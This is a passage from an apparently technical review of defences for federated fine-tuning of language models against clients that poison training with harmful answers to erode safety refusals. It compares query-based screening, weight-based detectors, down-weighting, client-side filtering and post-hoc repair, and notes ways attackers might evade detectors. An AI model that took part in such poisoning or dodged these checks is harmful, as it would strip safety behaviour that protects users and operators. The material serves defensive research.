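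Noh and Baek report that Llama Guard 3 can label 1,000 items in about a minute on one A100 data-centre GPU. At that rate, judging 156,000 answers would take 2.6 hours, about as long as the 2 hours 35 minutes Tao and colleagues report for an entire federated run without any defence. The comparison is rough because Tao and colleagues don't name their GPU, and longer answers take longer to judge. Their detector, which examines model weights, added only five minutes to the run.

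A fairer comparison is with Noh and Baek's training run, which took 140 minutes on four A100s, or 9.3 GPU-hours, for 50 rounds with five clients each. Testing all those local models would produce 130,000 answers. One A100 could judge them in about 2.2 hours, which would add 23% to the GPU time.

Generating the answers may take longer than judging them. At the 202 tokens per second that Schnabl and colleagues measured on the L40S, generating 40 million tokens would take 55 hours and cost about $48. In their enclave, it would take 251 days and cost about $2,300. A server that answers many queries at once can be much faster. At 5,000 tokens per second, for example, the job would take just over two hours. Phrase matching would remove almost all the cost of judging, but the server would still have to generate the answers.

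### Cheaper schedules

The next table compares several ways to reduce the work, using Noh and Baek's judging rate.

| Schedule | Answers | Judging time | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 520 queries for every client | 156,000 | 2 h 36 min | harm that no query covers |
| 100 random queries per client | 30,000 | 30 min | small falls |
| 100 queries, then the other 420 for the most suspicious 10% | 42,600 | 43 min | small falls that look normal in the first 100 |
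| All queries in a random fifth of rounds | 31,200 | 31 min | most individual updates |
| All queries in the first 20 rounds only | 31,200 | 31 min | clients that turn malicious later |

The two-stage schedule probably makes the best use of testing effort. It tests every update, so an attacker can't wait for a round without a test, but most of the effort goes to uncertain cases.

Testing only at the start is similar to the approach of Tao and colleagues, who freeze their ratings after 20 rounds. By then, almost every client in a federation of ten would have been tested at least once, but in a federation of 100 with three clients per round, 54% would never have been tested.

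The server can also stop testing a client as soon as the result is certain. If a client must answer at least 85% of 520 queries safely, it fails at its 79th unsafe answer. The forum company, with 58% unsafe answers, would fail after about 136 queries. But a client that answers 95% safely needs about 465 queries to reach the 442 safe answers required to pass. Since most clients are probably honest, stopping only when the result is certain saves few queries.

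Accepting a small risk of error saves far more queries. The sequential probability ratio test, a standard method, updates the odds that a client is malicious after each answer and stops once they strongly favour one side. Suppose honest models answer 95% of queries safely and malicious ones 75%, and the server accepts a 1% chance of error in each direction. It then needs an average of about 31 queries to pass an honest client and 20 to fail a malicious one. If malicious models answer 90% safely, the averages rise to about 270 and 220. A client whose rate of safe answers falls between 90% and 95% could take more than 520, so the server would need to limit the number of queries.

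These averages assume independent queries and a known rate for each group, but a server has neither. Thirty queries also can't cover all 44 types of harm in SORRY-Bench.

### A few institutions or thousands of phones

Individual testing is most practical in a federation of perhaps a dozen hospitals or banks. Xhemrishi and colleagues designed FedGT for this setting, with up to about 50 clients. The server can identify each client, and each client takes part often enough for the server to build a record of it. If a hospital's model fails, someone can ask the hospital what data it trained on. The members can also agree in a contract who may inspect adapters and how soon the server must delete them, although a contract doesn't physically prevent unauthorized inspection.

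Bonawitz and colleagues considered a very different system, with perhaps 10,000 phones out of ten million taking part in each round. Putting 520 queries to each phone's model would produce 5.2 million answers per round. One A100 would need 87 hours to judge them, so finishing in an hour would take 87 A100s. A record of past behaviour would be nearly useless, because a given phone has only about a 10% chance of taking part even once in 100 rounds. An attacker whose phone fails the test could also come back under a new identity, unless something ties each account to a real device.

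Group tests don't easily solve this. If 1% of phones are malicious, only 37% of groups of 100 contain no malicious phones, and that share falls toward zero as groups grow. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi and colleagues tried to adapt FedGT to federations where only some clients take part in each round, but got no meaningful results and dropped the idea. With equal shares, each phone supplies only a ten-thousandth of the new model, so its score matters much less than a hospital's. An operator at this scale would probably do better to keep secure aggregation and test the global model every round, even though that can't identify the phones responsible.

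## Screening by comparing updates instead of answers

A server can also screen clients by looking for unusual numbers in their updates, which requires no query set, judge or generated text. Most published defences for federated learning work this way. The older ones do little against clients that train on harmful answers, but newer detectors that learn from labelled examples do much better.

### Three older rules

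Krum, from 2017, measures how far each update lies from its neighbours. Write uₖ for client k's update, n for the number of clients in the round, and f for the number that the operator assumes to be malicious. Krum gives each client the score

score(k) = Σⱼ ‖uₖ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uₖ. It keeps the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

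The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each weight separately. A single extreme value can't move the median far, however large it is.

The next table applies Krum to an invented model with two weights and five clients, one of them malicious (f = 1).

| Client | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
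| B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| E (malicious) | 6.0 | −3.0 | 96.08 |

Plain averaging gives (2.02, 1.04), which is far from any honest client's update. Krum picks client A's update, (1.0, 2.0), and the median is (1.1, 2.0), so both rules remove nearly all of E's influence. But if E had sent (1.0, 2.2), both rules would have treated it like any other update.

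FoolsGold, from 2018, looks for the opposite pattern. It targets a single attacker who runs many fake clients that all push the model in the same direction. The server adds up each client's updates across rounds so far, compares the totals by cosine similarity, and reduces the weight of clients whose totals are too alike. The method assumes that honest clients have varied data and so send varied updates.

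### Why harmful training blends in

Ye and colleagues argue that all such rules fail here because harmful training resembles ordinary training. In their example, an honest client's answer to a question about making a sandwich begins "Certainly! First, you should", and a malicious client's answer about making a bomb begins almost identically. The two clients' updates therefore have much in common, and the part that concerns bombs is small by comparison.

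To test this, they set up a federation of ten clients, with two clients training on each of five datasets. Three datasets contained ordinary instruction data (LMSYS-Chat, WildChat and Dromedary-verbose) and two contained harmful data (BeaverTails and a machine-written set). At round 100 they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, and the malicious clients' updates did not form a visible cluster. Krum, FoolsGold and two other methods all gave some weight to malicious clients, and Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

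The same weakness shows in the safety of the finished models. In the Llama 2 federation whose MD-Judge score fell from 66.15% to 25.96% under attack, the attacked model scored 23.85% with the median, 25.00% with FoolsGold and 27.88% with Krum.

The small rounds may account for some of this. Krum's original guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients, which is five for a single attacker, but the standard experiment draws three. With n = 3 and f = 1, Krum's formula leaves no neighbours to compare, so using Krum there means relaxing the formula. Attackers can also control the median of three values when two or more of the clients are malicious, which happens in about 18% of rounds. The similarity analysis does not have this problem because it compares ten clients at once.

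The older methods sometimes help. When two of ten clients were malicious and the honest clients held WildChat data, plain averaging scored 36.15% by phrase matching, Krum 53.08% and DnC 56.73%. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes a preset number of clients that stand out along it. With only one malicious client, however, both methods scored about 48%, below the 54.81% for plain averaging, which makes them hard to rely on.

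### The 2026 comparison

Tao and colleagues compared seven older defences, including Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold and DnC, with three versions of their own detector. Three of the ten clients were malicious and held BeaverTails data. The table gives the MD-Judge scores of the finished global models.

| Defence | Llama 3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
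|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Best of the seven older defences | 20.58 (Multi-Krum) | 7.69 (FoolsGold) | 67.12 (DnC) | 64.62 (DnC) |
| Trained detector, step version | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Trained detector, client version | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
| Trained detector, shadow version | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

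On Llama, the older defences barely helped. With WildChat data, all seven scored slightly below plain averaging. The shadow version of the detector restored the model to roughly the level it reaches without an attack.

The Qwen results are less one-sided. DnC recovered nearly half of the lost safety with LMSYS-Chat data and beat two of the three versions of the new detector. It still left the model about 30 points less safe than it would have been without the attack. Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical defences fail when clients train adapters, but their Qwen figures don't support so strong a claim. It is unclear why the older methods work better on Qwen.

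### A detector trained on labelled updates

Before the real training began, Tao and colleagues collected examples of benign and malicious updates for the detector by simulating a federation in which half of the clients were malicious. For the first ten rounds, they recorded how each client's adapter had changed after every local step.

They used only the B matrices in the model's first layer, a small part of each adapter. For each matrix, they calculated the change Bₜ − B₀, where B₀ is the matrix at the start of local training and Bₜ is the same matrix after t steps. They put the entries of these changes into one vector, x, and divided it by its length to get x̃. Llama 3.1-8B's adapters have 3.41 million weights over 32 layers, or about 107,000 per layer, and x covers only the B matrices in one layer.

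The detector itself is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics:

s = σ(a · x̃ + c), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a holds one coefficient for each entry of x̃, and c is a constant. Training on the labelled examples sets a and c so that s is near 1 for malicious updates and near 0 for honest ones. An update counts as malicious if s is at least 0.8. Because x̃ always has length 1, the detector responds only to the direction of an update, so a client can't change its score by scaling its update up or down. (For the same reason, the detector won't notice an update that is abnormally large.)

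The three versions apply this classifier at different points:

- The step version classifies the adapter after each of the client's ten local steps and keeps a running tally of the results.
- The client version classifies only the final adapter of the round and averages the client's scores over the rounds it has taken part in.
- The shadow version classifies the steps of a second adapter, which each client trains at a constant learning rate and which never enters the global model.

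In each case the results determine how much weight the client gets in the average.

Only the client version works with what a client normally returns. For the other two, the server would also need the adapter's first-layer B matrices from every local step, and would have to trust the client to send the real ones. This isn't a problem in a simulation, where the experimenters control every client. The client version was the weakest of the three on LMSYS-Chat data with both Llama and Qwen.

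The shadow version also doubles both the number of trainable weights, to 6.82 million, and the reported GPU memory, from 20.62 to 41.24 gigabytes. Every client needs the extra memory, so phones can't run this version, though a hospital's data centre may be able to.

On Llama, the shadow version caught at least 99.35% of malicious steps in every combination of dataset and attacker, and wrongly flagged at most 0.57% of honest ones. The step version wrongly flagged between 5% and 18%, and the client version between 2.5% and 17%. These percentages fit a run of 20 rounds with three clients per round, which produces 60 client updates, or 600 single steps. With two malicious clients in ten, for example, a run would have 46 honest client updates, and even if none were wrongly flagged, the true false alarm rate could still be about 6%. The shadow version is clearly better than the others, but a single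 run can't show that it almost never makes a mistake.

The detector also keeps working when honest clients are no longer in the majority, while rules based on neighbours or medians can't be expected to. With five malicious clients in ten, the shadow version on Llama scored 75.38% with LMSYS-Chat data, almost the same as with two. With WildChat data it fell from 46.92% to 41.54%, far above the 5.00% for plain averaging.

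### How both findings can hold

Ye and colleagues found no clusters among the updates and concluded that a server can hardly tell honest and malicious clients apart by their weights. Tao and colleagues found that a very simple classifier can distinguish them. The two results are compatible because cosine similarity compares whole updates, while a trained classifier compares them along one direction chosen to separate the groups.

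Suppose an update has 10,000 entries, each of which varies randomly between clients with a standard deviation of 1. Along one particular direction, honest clients average −3 and malicious clients average +3. The squared distance is then about 20,000 between two honest updates and about 20,036 between an honest and a malicious one. These distances vary by about 280 by chance, so the extra 36 is too small to detect, and any rule based on distances will fail. But a server that knows the right direction can measure each update along it and divide the clients at zero, misclassifying about one client in 740.

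The labels are used to find that direction. Krum, the median and FoolsGold have no labels, so they have to treat all 10,000 entries alike and cannot pick out the few that matter.

The two groups also looked at different stages of training. The detector learned from the first ten rounds, while the similarity analysis used round 100, when the learning rate was close to its minimum and the global model had already absorbed many rounds of harmful data. Tao and colleagues found that the detector's precision fell as training went on, so a difference is probably hardest to find at round 100.

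The plots by Tao and colleagues are weaker evidence for a learnable boundary than they look. They show honest and malicious updates in separate groups, but they were made with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the view that best separates the groups. Because each update has tens of thousands of entries and there are far fewer updates than that, a view that separates the groups nearly always exists, even for random labels. The detection rates in the federated runs are better evidence, because the clients there trained on examples that were not in the detector's training data.

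Those rates don't show what the detector has learned to recognise. In these experiments, every honest client held data from one of two chat collections, every malicious client held data from one of two harmful collections, and the same four collections supplied the detector's training examples. BeaverTails answers may also differ from chatbot conversations in length, layout and tone. A detector that had only learned to tell the collections apart would get the same scores, but it might flag an honest clinic whose notes resemble neither chat collection. Testing the detector on honest clients with medical, legal or programming data would help to settle this, but the published experiments include no such clients.

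### The limits of a fixed detector

One of the three limitations Tao and colleagues name is that the clients' adapters have to start from the same random numbers as the adapters used to train the detector. The model computes with W₀ + BA, so the gradient for B is the gradient for the whole matrix multiplied by Aᵀ. If A starts from different random values, training on the same data changes different entries of B, and the coefficients in a no longer match them. A server that sends out the first adapter can choose the starting values and train a detector to match. This would be harder in a federation that starts from an existing adapter or lets clients set up their own.

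A detector built for one base model also works poorly on another, because different models, and even different versions of one model, change in different ways when they train on the same data. The operator therefore has to repeat the simulation, including the training on harmful data, whenever the federation adopts a new base model.

The remaining limitation is that the detector loses precision in later rounds, which led them to freeze the step and client ratings. The falling learning rate contributes to this loss because it makes updates look less and less like those from the first ten rounds, which they used to train the detector.

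### Updating the detector as tasks change

In a federation that runs for years, the kind of training data will change, and attackers may turn to new kinds of harm. Ma and colleagues (October 2026) update the detector at the start of each new task, using labelled examples of honest and malicious training for that task.

Retraining a classifier on new examples tends to spoil its performance on old ones. To limit this, they record the main directions in which the detector's inputs varied in earlier tasks and store them as the columns of a matrix U. If ordinary training would change a layer's weights by D, the method changes them by

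D − DUUᵀ

instead. For any old input x that is a combination of the columns of U, this change has no effect, since UUᵀx = x and so (D − DUUᵀ)x = Dx − Dx = 0. The detector can still learn from whatever in the new inputs lies outside those directions.

They sorted nearly 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from 34 collections into five areas of harm. They trained on four in turn and kept the fifth, discrimination and interpersonal harm, as an unseen task. The honest clients' data included harmful requests with safe answers as well as ordinary questions. This is a better test than one in which only malicious clients hold harmful requests, because a detector can't succeed just by recognising the subject of the question.

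The table shows how accurately each detector classified updates on the unseen task, without retraining for it. The second column of results comes from a run with the four earlier tasks in a different order.

| Detector | Main order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, step version | 90.33% | 93.00% |
| Tao and colleagues, client version | 91.67% | 88.33% |
| Tao and colleagues, shadow version | 77.17% | 94.40% |
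| Ma and colleagues, without protected directions | 96.30% | 89.93% |
| Ma and colleagues, full method | 96.60% | 95.87% |

The full method performed best in both task orders, but its lead depended heavily on the order. Protecting the old directions added 0.3 points in one order and almost six in the other. The shadow version was nearly perfect in its designers' own tests but misclassified almost a quarter of the updates in the main order, so a detector's accuracy on familiar attacks is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

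Better detection improved the finished model only slightly. After training on the unseen task in the main order, the global model's MD-Judge score was 96.97%, 0.47 points above the best rival. The protection against forgetting was also incomplete. By the end of the fourth task in that order, accuracy on the earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 6.5 points, compared with about one point for the client and shadow versions. Overall accuracy was still higher, at 94.51% compared with 92.50% for the best of the other three.

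To use this method, a server has to produce labelled attacks for every new task. Ma and colleagues had labels in their experiments because they had decided which clients were malicious. They did not test attackers that coordinate or adapt to the detector.

### Screening without labelled attacks

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, August 2026) tries to screen client models without labelled examples. It examines only a model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between its larger components. These layers have few weights but recur throughout the model, so changes in them may reflect how a client's training changed the whole model.

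The server stores the latest normalisation changes from every client it has seen. For each weight, it computes the median stored change and the typical distance from that median. It then divides each current client's changes by these typical distances, and the client's deviation score is the median size of the results.

To decide which clients to exclude, the server tests whether the current clients look more like one group or two. It fits a single bell-shaped distribution to their changes, then a mixture of two, and compares the fits using a standard criterion that penalises the more complex model. If one group fits better, the server keeps every client. If two fit better, it keeps the group with the lower deviation scores. Unlike Krum and DnC, this method doesn't require the operator to guess how many clients are malicious.

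Li and colleagues tested this method with 200 clients, 20 per round, on three small language models trained from scratch. With 40% of the clients malicious, it beat all six rivals on every model. On a GPT-style model with evenly distributed data, its perplexity was 1,282, against 1,450 for the best rival (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Raising the malicious share from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 3% with this method, 17% with Multi-Krum and 28% with plain averaging.

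The malicious clients in these tests replaced every word the model was supposed to predict with a random one, which is very different from training on harmful answers. Random words directly contradict what honest clients teach, so if Ye and colleagues are right about why older defences fail, this attack should be easier to detect. Nobody seems to have tested whether normalisation layers change differently when a client trains on fluent instructions for building a bomb, and perplexity would not show whether the global model had become willing to give them.

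The method also doesn't fit the usual federation of adapters, because its clients return whole models. Clients that train only B and A leave the normalisation layers frozen, so every signature would be zero. A server could ask clients to train those layers as well, which for Llama 3.1-8B would add about 266,000 weights, or roughly 8%, to a 3.41-million-weight adapter. The threat model assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and excludes attackers that imitate honest changes in the normalisation layers or return under new identities.

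### Updates or answers

Comparing updates takes far less computing time than judging answers. Tao and colleagues' detector added only minutes to a training run, whereas judging every client's answers to AdvBench would take hours. The detector has to be built beforehand by simulating ten rounds, which is little work compared with running a hundred real ones.

A trained detector needs labelled examples of harmful updates, made with the same base model and starting adapter as the real federation. A test of answers needs harmful queries and a judge. Others have already built both, and they work with any model that produces text, though the operator still has to choose a new pass mark for each base model. Krum, the median and the method of Li and colleagues need no labels, but none has proved dependable against training on harmful answers.

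Test results based on answers are also much easier to explain. If a hospital fails a query test, the operator can show it the 30 questions that its model answered dangerously, and the hospital can dispute the judge's verdicts or look for the cause in its data. A weight detector produces only a number between 0 and 1, based on thousands of entries in the model's first layer that mean nothing to a reader. The number doesn't show what kind of harm the model might cause, or whether it would cause any. That may be too little to justify excluding a member from a federation whose members have contracts with one another.

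Each approach probably misses some cases that the other catches. A detector can recognise harmful training after a few local steps, perhaps before the model answers any request it used to refuse, and it doesn't need anyone to have written the right question. But it recognises only training that resembles its examples. A client that weakens the model's refusals by training on harmless data may produce an update that looks like an honest client's. A query test would catch the lost refusals whatever caused them, provided enough answers change in one round.

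The studies of weight-based screening also leave out clients with mixed data. Tao and colleagues and Ma and colleagues trained their malicious clients only on harmful answers. An ordinary company whose records are 5% abusive messages would send an update somewhere between those of the benign and malicious clients, and neither study shows what score it would get.

A server could use both methods by running the detector on every update and putting its harmful queries only to the clients that the detector flagged. On Llama with LMSYS-Chat data and three malicious clients in ten, the client version of the detector caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged 7.5% of honest ones. If those rates held in a federation where 1% of clients were malicious, it would flag about 25 of 300 updates. Testing those on AdvBench would take 13,000 answers, compared with 156,000 for all 300, and would clear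 many of the honest clients. The server would still miss any malicious client that the detector passed, so it should also test a few unflagged clients at random.

No known study runs both kinds of screening on the same clients. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by saving the local models from a run like those of Tao and colleagues, running a set of queries on each, and checking whether the safe-response rate or the detector better identifies the malicious ones. The same data would show how far the safe-response rate falls in a single round of harmful training.

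## Excluding, down-weighting or correcting a client that fails

When a client fails a test of its answers or weights, the server can exclude its update or, less harshly, give it less weight in the average. It can also correct the problem by having clients clean their data before training or by repairing the global model afterwards. Researchers have measured most of these responses on federated language models, but apparently never after a test that used harmful queries.

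### Exclusion

When the server excludes a client, the remaining clients have more influence on the global model. In the standard experiment, three of the ten clients are malicious and the server draws three clients each round. About 71% of rounds include at least one malicious client, and about 18% include at least two. In nearly all of that 18%, a perfect test would leave a single honest client, whose local model would become the new global model. Any quirk of that client's data would then reach everyone undiluted. If the server drew five clients instead, at least three would be honest in 92% of rounds, but two more clients would have to train each time.

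Excluding a client also discards its acceptable data. In Noh and Baek's experiment, each of the 20 clients held about 700 acceptable responses and 300 harmful ones, so excluding a client would discard more than two acceptable responses for every harmful one. Because all the clients had the same mixture, a pass mark strict enough to fail one would probably fail most of the others too.

Excluding a client does more harm when no other client has similar data. If ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data and only one keeps its records in Welsh, excluding that hospital removes a tenth of the federation's data, including all of its Welsh records. According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), existing methods often favour clients whose data fit the dominant patterns, and undervalue or exclude those with rare or minority data. Screening for lost refusals could add to this bias, because unfamiliar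 training data seem to weaken a model's refusals more than familiar data do.

*FedPCA* (2025) describes a way to tell clients with rare data from clients with wrongly labelled data. Both kinds have a high loss, so the server also collects a dispersion score from each client and uses the two measures to sort clients into three groups. Rare data tend to give a high loss with low dispersion, while wrong labels give a loss that is too high for the client's dispersion score. A safe-response rate has the same weakness as loss, and the pattern of failures might serve as the second measure, though nobody seems to have tested this. A clinic with unusual but harmless records might fail only on queries about drugs, whereas a client that trained on harmful answers of every kind should fail across the whole list of queries.

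A wrong verdict can also drive members out of the federation. A hospital that the server accuses of poisoning the model may withdraw permanently, and other members may worry that they will be accused next. Temporary suspension limits the damage. Islam et al. (2025), in *FairEquityFL*, simulated a federation of connected vehicles in which the server temporarily suspended clients that crossed a threshold for accuracy or loss. They acknowledged that suspension gives clients unequal opportunities to take part, but accepted this for the sake of better security and performance.

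### Giving a suspect less weight

Tao and colleagues keep every client in the average but multiply its weight by a safety factor vₖ between 0 and 1, which comes from their weight-based detector. The new global model is

w′ = w + Σₖ [nₖvₖ / Σⱼ nⱼvⱼ] (wₖ − w)

This is FedAvg with nₖvₖ in place of nₖ. If every client has the same factor, the factors cancel and the formula becomes ordinary FedAvg. That is harmless when all the clients look safe, but not when they all look dangerous. The server therefore skips the round and keeps the old global model if the average factor is below 0.2. The next table shows four invented rounds with three clients that hold equal amounts of data.

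| Safety factors | Average factor | What the server does | Shares of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | averages | 47%, 47%, 5% |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | averages | 82%, 9%, 9% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | averages | 33% each |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | skips the round | would have been 33% each |

In the first round, the suspect's share falls from 33% to about 5%. In the third, three fairly suspicious clients get the same shares as three trustworthy ones would, which is a flaw in the method. The server could fix this by leaving the safety factors out of the denominator. Clients with factors of 0.3 would then move the global model only 30% as far as usual, so training would slow down whenever the detector was unsure.

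A suspect client's influence depends on how the detector's output is converted into a weighting factor. The client version of the detector, which looks only at the final adapter of each round, uses a deliberately gentle conversion. Even a client flagged with full confidence keeps a factor of about 0.13. That client would supply 6% of the new model alongside two clients that look entirely clean, and two such suspects would together supply 21% alongside one clean client.

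The shadow version is much stricter. Its factor is the share of training steps that look benign, raised to the seventh power, so a client whose steps all look suspicious gets a factor of zero and is in effect excluded. One suspicious step in ten cuts the factor to 0.48. An honest client with one step in ten wrongly flagged would still contribute, but its share would fall from 33% to 19% if the other two clients had no suspicious steps.

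A server that screens with queries could use each client's safe-response rate as its factor, but the raw rate would reduce a failing client's weight too little. In the invented round with the clinic, the software firm and the forum company, the forum company's rate of 42% would lower its share of the new model only from 50% to 32%. Raising the rates to the seventh power would lower it to about 0.5%, but would also give an honest client with a rate of 75% a factor of only 0.13. If all the clients had such rates, the server would skip every round. It would be better to divide each client's rate by that of the global model it received, cap the result at 1, and then raise it to the seventh power.

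Down-weighting gives good safety results, as the comparison of detectors showed, but it can make the model less helpful. On Llama 3.1-8B with WildChat data, a federation without attackers scored 4.17 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. With three malicious clients holding BeaverTails data, the step version scored 3.02, while the client and shadow versions scored 3.95 and 4.10. The step version also stayed near 3 with two, four or five malicious clients, so the drop was probably not due to chance. The drop did not occur when the harmful data were machine-written, and Tao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

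### Suppressing only part of an update

A single factor applies equally to a client's whole update, but harmful training may change some parts of the model more than others. Ma and colleagues therefore add a second adjustment for each module, meaning each weight matrix that an adapter changes.

For every module, the server keeps a running record of how large accepted updates have been and in which direction they have pointed. When client k sends an update for module m, the server calculates a deviation, Dₖₘ, which grows if the update is larger than past ones or points in a different direction. Small differences within a set tolerance don't count. The server then multiplies the client's change to that module by

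gₖₘ = exp(−η(1 − vₖ)Dₖₘ)

where vₖ is again the client's safety factor and η sets the strength of the suppression. A client with vₖ = 1 keeps its full change however unusual it is, because the exponent is then zero. For illustration, take η = 1 and a deviation of 2. A client with a safety factor of 0.9 keeps 82% of its change to the module, and one with a factor of 0.1 keeps 17%. Requiring both signs of trouble protects an honest client whose data are merely different, provided the detector has not also flagged it.

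The server doesn't redistribute what it suppresses, so the affected module stays closer to its old value. It adds only updates that look safe and deviate little to its record, which makes it harder for an attacker to shift the standard of comparison. As in Tao and colleagues' method, the server skips a round if the clients' average safety factor is too low.

The benefit of module-level suppression depended on whether the detector had trained on that kind of harm. After the four tasks whose harms it had trained on, the global model's MD-Judge score was 95.98% with suppression and 95.63% without. On the fifth task, which was new to the detector, the score was 96.97% with suppression and 93.01% without. With the earlier tasks in a different order, suppression made no difference to their average score but raised the score on the new task from 92.54% to 98.14%. A likely reason is that the detector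 stayed fixed during the new task while the record of past updates kept adapting. Module-level suppression therefore seems most useful when the detector is out of date.

### Cleaning the data on the client

Excluding or down-weighting a client also reduces what the model learns from that client's harmless examples. If the client removed its harmful examples before training, the model could still learn from the rest. Noh and Baek had the server fine-tune Llama Guard 3 as a filter and send it to every client. Each client used the filter to label its own examples and trained only on those labelled safe.

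The filter raised the global model's AdvBench score from 72.5 to 81.2 with FedAvg and from 72.7 to 78.8 with SCAFFOLD. The improvement was limited because the filter made many mistakes. Its recall and precision imply that it removed about 4,400 of the 6,000 harmful responses, but also about 3,400 of the 14,000 acceptable ones. Harmful responses would still make up around 13% of the data, down from 30%. Helpfulness, already badly damaged, fell slightly further, from 2.7 to 2.4.

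Llama Guard 3 has eight billion weights, which is too many for most phones. Zhu and colleagues' system, FedDetox, uses a much smaller filter. They trained MobileBERT, which has 25 million weights, to reproduce Llama Guard's labels on about 14,000 examples. Where Llama Guard had missed an unsafe example, they corrected the label. Each client runs the filter on its own device, so its examples stay there.

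The system also replaces the harmful examples instead of deleting them. Clients train on preference data. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and dispreferred response y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of it, β controls how far p may move from p₀, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the weight detector. Training lowers L by making y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely than they were under p₀. When the filter flags a prompt, the client sets y⁺ to a standard refusal and y⁻ to the original harmful response, so the example trains the model to refuse instead of comply.

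Replacing the flagged examples worked much better than deleting them. Deletion lowered the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer from 30.8% to 25.6%, whereas replacement lowered it to 14.0%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "knowledge void", in which the model is no longer trained on harmful examples but never learns what to refuse. However, training on harmless data alone leaves the same void and was about as safe as replacement. It is more likely that the filter missed some harmful examples and the added refusals counteracted them.

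Training on so many refusals did little to make the model refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, it refused 5.6% of harmless prompts after training with FedDetox, compared with 2.8% after training on the mixed data and 7.2% for the original chatbot. FedDetox only partly prevented a drop in the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score was 45.8% after training on harmless data, 33.9% after training on the mixed data and 38.9% with FedDetox.

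The small filter checks only the prompt, so it would miss exchanges like the one about buying a company's stock, where only the answer is harmful. It might also flag a developer's ordinary question about vulnerable code and replace a useful answer with a refusal.

Like self-testing, filtering depends on the client's cooperation. A malicious client can switch the filter off, or run it and then train on the harmful examples anyway, and the server can't inspect the data. Zhu and colleagues assume that clients are unaware of the harmful material and willing to remove it. For such clients, filtering is the better first response because it keeps the rest of the client's data in use without accusing the client of wrongdoing. The server can then screen the client's model to check whether the data was filtered thoroughly enough, or at all.

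### Repairing the combined model

The server can also average all the client models as usual and then fine-tune the global model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned once, after the last of 100 rounds, training the global adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. These included harmful requests with harmless replies, and ordinary requests with helpful replies to keep the model from becoming less useful.

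They compared three sources for these examples. The first was an existing dataset. The second was another language model, which they asked to invent questions a malicious user might ask. They then gave each question back to that model, warned it that the question was dangerous, and asked for a safe response. The third source was the attacked model, given the same prompts. The table gives the results for Llama 2-7B with three malicious clients in ten, all holding BeaverTails data. Helpfulness is the first-turn MT-Bench score.

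| Global model | MD-Judge, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | MD-Judge, WildChat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no repair | 66.15 | 4.19 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 25.96 | 4.14 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.23 | 4.11 | 17.50 | 4.85 |
| Repair with another model's examples | 84.23 | 4.23 | 82.12 | 4.33 |
| Repair with the attacked model's own examples | 72.88 | 3.73 | 57.69 | 4.39 |

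Repairing the LMSYS-Chat model with examples from another model made it much safer than the model that nobody had attacked. Its helpfulness probably stayed about the same, because the paper shows a rise from 4.14 to 4.23 in one place but lists 4.14 for this repair in another. Repair with the existing dataset worked poorly, especially for the WildChat model. Even the attacked model could write useful examples for its own repair when the prompt warned of the danger, but this made the LMSYS-Chat model less helpful.

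The repair improved safety even without an attack, raising the MD-Judge score from 43.27% to 74.62% when Ye and colleagues applied it to a WildChat federation with no malicious clients. Their Llama 2 had no safety training before the experiment, so the repair was partly its first substantial training in refusing harmful requests, and a chatbot that already had such training would improve less.

Noh and Baek started from a finished chatbot and repaired it after every round using constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. The operator writes a list of principles, such as a rule against harmful responses, and has a language model criticise and revise its own answers to follow them. The model is then trained on the revised answers. One full pass through this data took 80 minutes on four A100 GPUs, too slow to repeat every round, so they stopped after 50 training steps,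 which took 3.2 minutes.

The final model's AdvBench score was 96.2, close to the original chatbot's 99.6, and its helpfulness recovered from 2.7 to 5.8. Adding the client-side filter barely changed the AdvBench score, to 96.3, but raised the score on HHH, a test in which the model picks the better of two responses, from 57.3 to 63.7.

The AdvBench scores come from phrase matching, so a model can score better by learning stock refusals. The repair data and the harmful training data also both came from SQuARe. The server therefore had examples of the kind of material its clients held, whereas a real server would have to guess what that material was.

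### Whether repair makes screening unnecessary

If the server can restore safety after averaging, it may not need to test clients at all. Repairing the averaged model requires no access to individual updates, so it works under secure aggregation. It can't exclude an honest client by mistake, and it also works when nearly every client holds some harmful material, as in Noh and Baek's experiment.

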